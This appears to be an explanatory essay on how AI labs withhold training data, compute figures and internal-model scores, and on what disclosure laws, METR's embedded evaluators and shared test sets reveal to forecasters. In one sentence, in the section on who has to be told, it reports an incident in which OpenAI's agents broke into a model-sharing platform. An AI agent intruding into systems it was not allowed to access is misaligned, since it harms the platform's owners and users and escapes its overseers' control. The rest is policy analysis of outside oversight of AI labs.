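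The disclosure resolves only some of the uncertainty. McCandlish gave an upper limit that applies to most of the models, but no figure for any single one. If compute explains less of the recent progress than people thought, methods must explain more, and those remain secret. He expects progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the research on algorithms. Anthropic also knows little more about its rivals than anyone else does. It believes that it trains more efficiently than they do, but McCandlish acknowledges that it doesn't have their data.

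### What companies keep to themselves

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of disclosure, scores 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, which reports that leading companies increasingly withhold details such as dataset sizes, parameter counts and the cost of computation. The fall overstates the decline in disclosure, because the team made several indicators harder this time and added companies it had never scored before, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Still, an average of 40 is low, since the indicators cover information that a company could publish.

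For forecasting, these are the gaps that matter most:

| Withheld | What publishing it would settle | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a test resembles something the model practised on | How well the model handles problems far from that data |
| Compute for each model | How much of a gain came from scale | Which change in method produced the rest |
| Training recipes | Whether a jump in scores came from a new technique | Whether the next technique will work |
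| Scores and dates of internal models | How far the public lags, and the true slope of the trend | What a model that nobody has trained will do |

Training data would help most with extrapolation to new inputs. It is also the evidence companies are least likely to release, since they have spent billions of dollars on it and authors have sued over some of it. The last row of the table is the easiest to fill.

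### Who has to be told

The Index team points out, in an announcement that Writing Partners (2026) reposted, that California and the European Union have both passed laws requiring transparency about the risks of the most advanced AI.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act obliges a company to publish its training recipes or the scores of its unreleased models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, though they may remove trade secrets. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and, if the EU's AI Office asks, to give it technical documentation that includes the compute used. Officials may therefore have information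 that forecasters lack.

McCandlish's disclosure showed that most of this year's Claude models fall below the Californian threshold. He also said that, because regulation relied on the threshold, it did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June it has recommended 10^25, which it expects to catch more of its own models than of most other developers'. Secrecy hampered the legislature, which set the limit in units that only the companies could measure.

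Voluntary commitments fill some of the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Critics question how binding such commitments are. In a list of complaints reproduced by thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, where the company uses models that the public can't see.

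### The argument for secrecy

McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that exactly what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster rivals would worsen the dangers that worry METR. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said the company was still weighing it.

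Companies withhold evidence partly for ordinary commercial reasons. Their second reason is stronger than critics sometimes allow: they may be unable to publish the evidence without helping competitors. If one change to reinforcement learning produced a large part of the gain, a description of that change would be both the best evidence about future progress and the information a competitor would most like to have.

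The concern about helping rivals applies to only some of what Anthropic withholds. A rival cannot learn how to build a model from the date its training finished. Anthropic seems to see the difference, because a month later McCandlish released the figure on compute, acknowledging some competitive harm but judging the matter too important to keep secret.

Critics also object that the company that benefits from a redaction gets to decide on it. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to assessing a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report at all, and endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full text. A subpoena is a good answer to the roadmap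 argument, since legislators could read the evidence without publishing it. It would help forecasters less, because the public would have to trust Congress's reading as well as METR's.

### Ways to let outsiders see more

The easiest remedy is for companies to publish figures regularly. These could include loss curves, although differences in text and tokenizers make them hard to compare between companies. Another example is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI fully autonomous. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request, under human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable numbers, but acknowledges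 that no standard method exists and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky. Anthropic also defines the levels itself, so part of the rise could come from a change in how it applies them.

Embedded evaluators see far more. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the contents. These terms are better than those of the eleven-week investigation, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, and the architecture could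 help explain a jump in efficiency.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms are still being negotiated. METR has proposed that all developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on their access.

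Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators, which experts told Reuters is a concern. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but this is too generous because those inspectors work for the state and banks can't choose them.

With shared test sets, an outside body would hold problems and texts that no company had seen, run them on every developer's models, including unreleased ones, and publish the scores with the date each model finished training. Microsoft and OpenAI did something like this for a single number when Microsoft measured its base model's loss on OpenAI's code. The scores would show how strong a model is but not how to build it, so the roadmap argument hardly applies. Someone drawing trend lines would gain more from these scores than from loss curves or a redacted investigation. To learn why a trend had changed, evaluators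 would still have to read the company's records and talk to its staff.

### What access did not settle

METR's experience gives some idea of how much uncertainty would remain after full disclosure. Before the investigation, published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from no change to a factor of 4.3, which came from the steepest line the company had fitted to its own scores in the spring. After eleven weeks with the private data, METR still would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. The range had shrunk from about 2.1 doublings to 1.2. The comparison is crude, and some of the narrowing came from six more months of models rather than from access to the data. Still, more than half of the range remained, even though the question was about the recent past at one company that had opened many of its records.

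According to METR, much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it into a single picture. METR's team still disagreed among themselves at the end. The index's bias towards checkable tasks would make the estimate too high, but METR also lists signs that the estimate is too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had at times understated real-world effects.

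More documents would not remove that difficulty. Several things changed at Anthropic in late 2025, and nobody can observe how the same year would have gone there without AI assistance. Separating the causes takes a randomised experiment, and no company has published one on that scale. Questions about the next model are harder still, because a company's files can contain at most its staff's own forecasts. METR had seen such forecasts, along with everything else on the list, and was still not confident about the year ahead.
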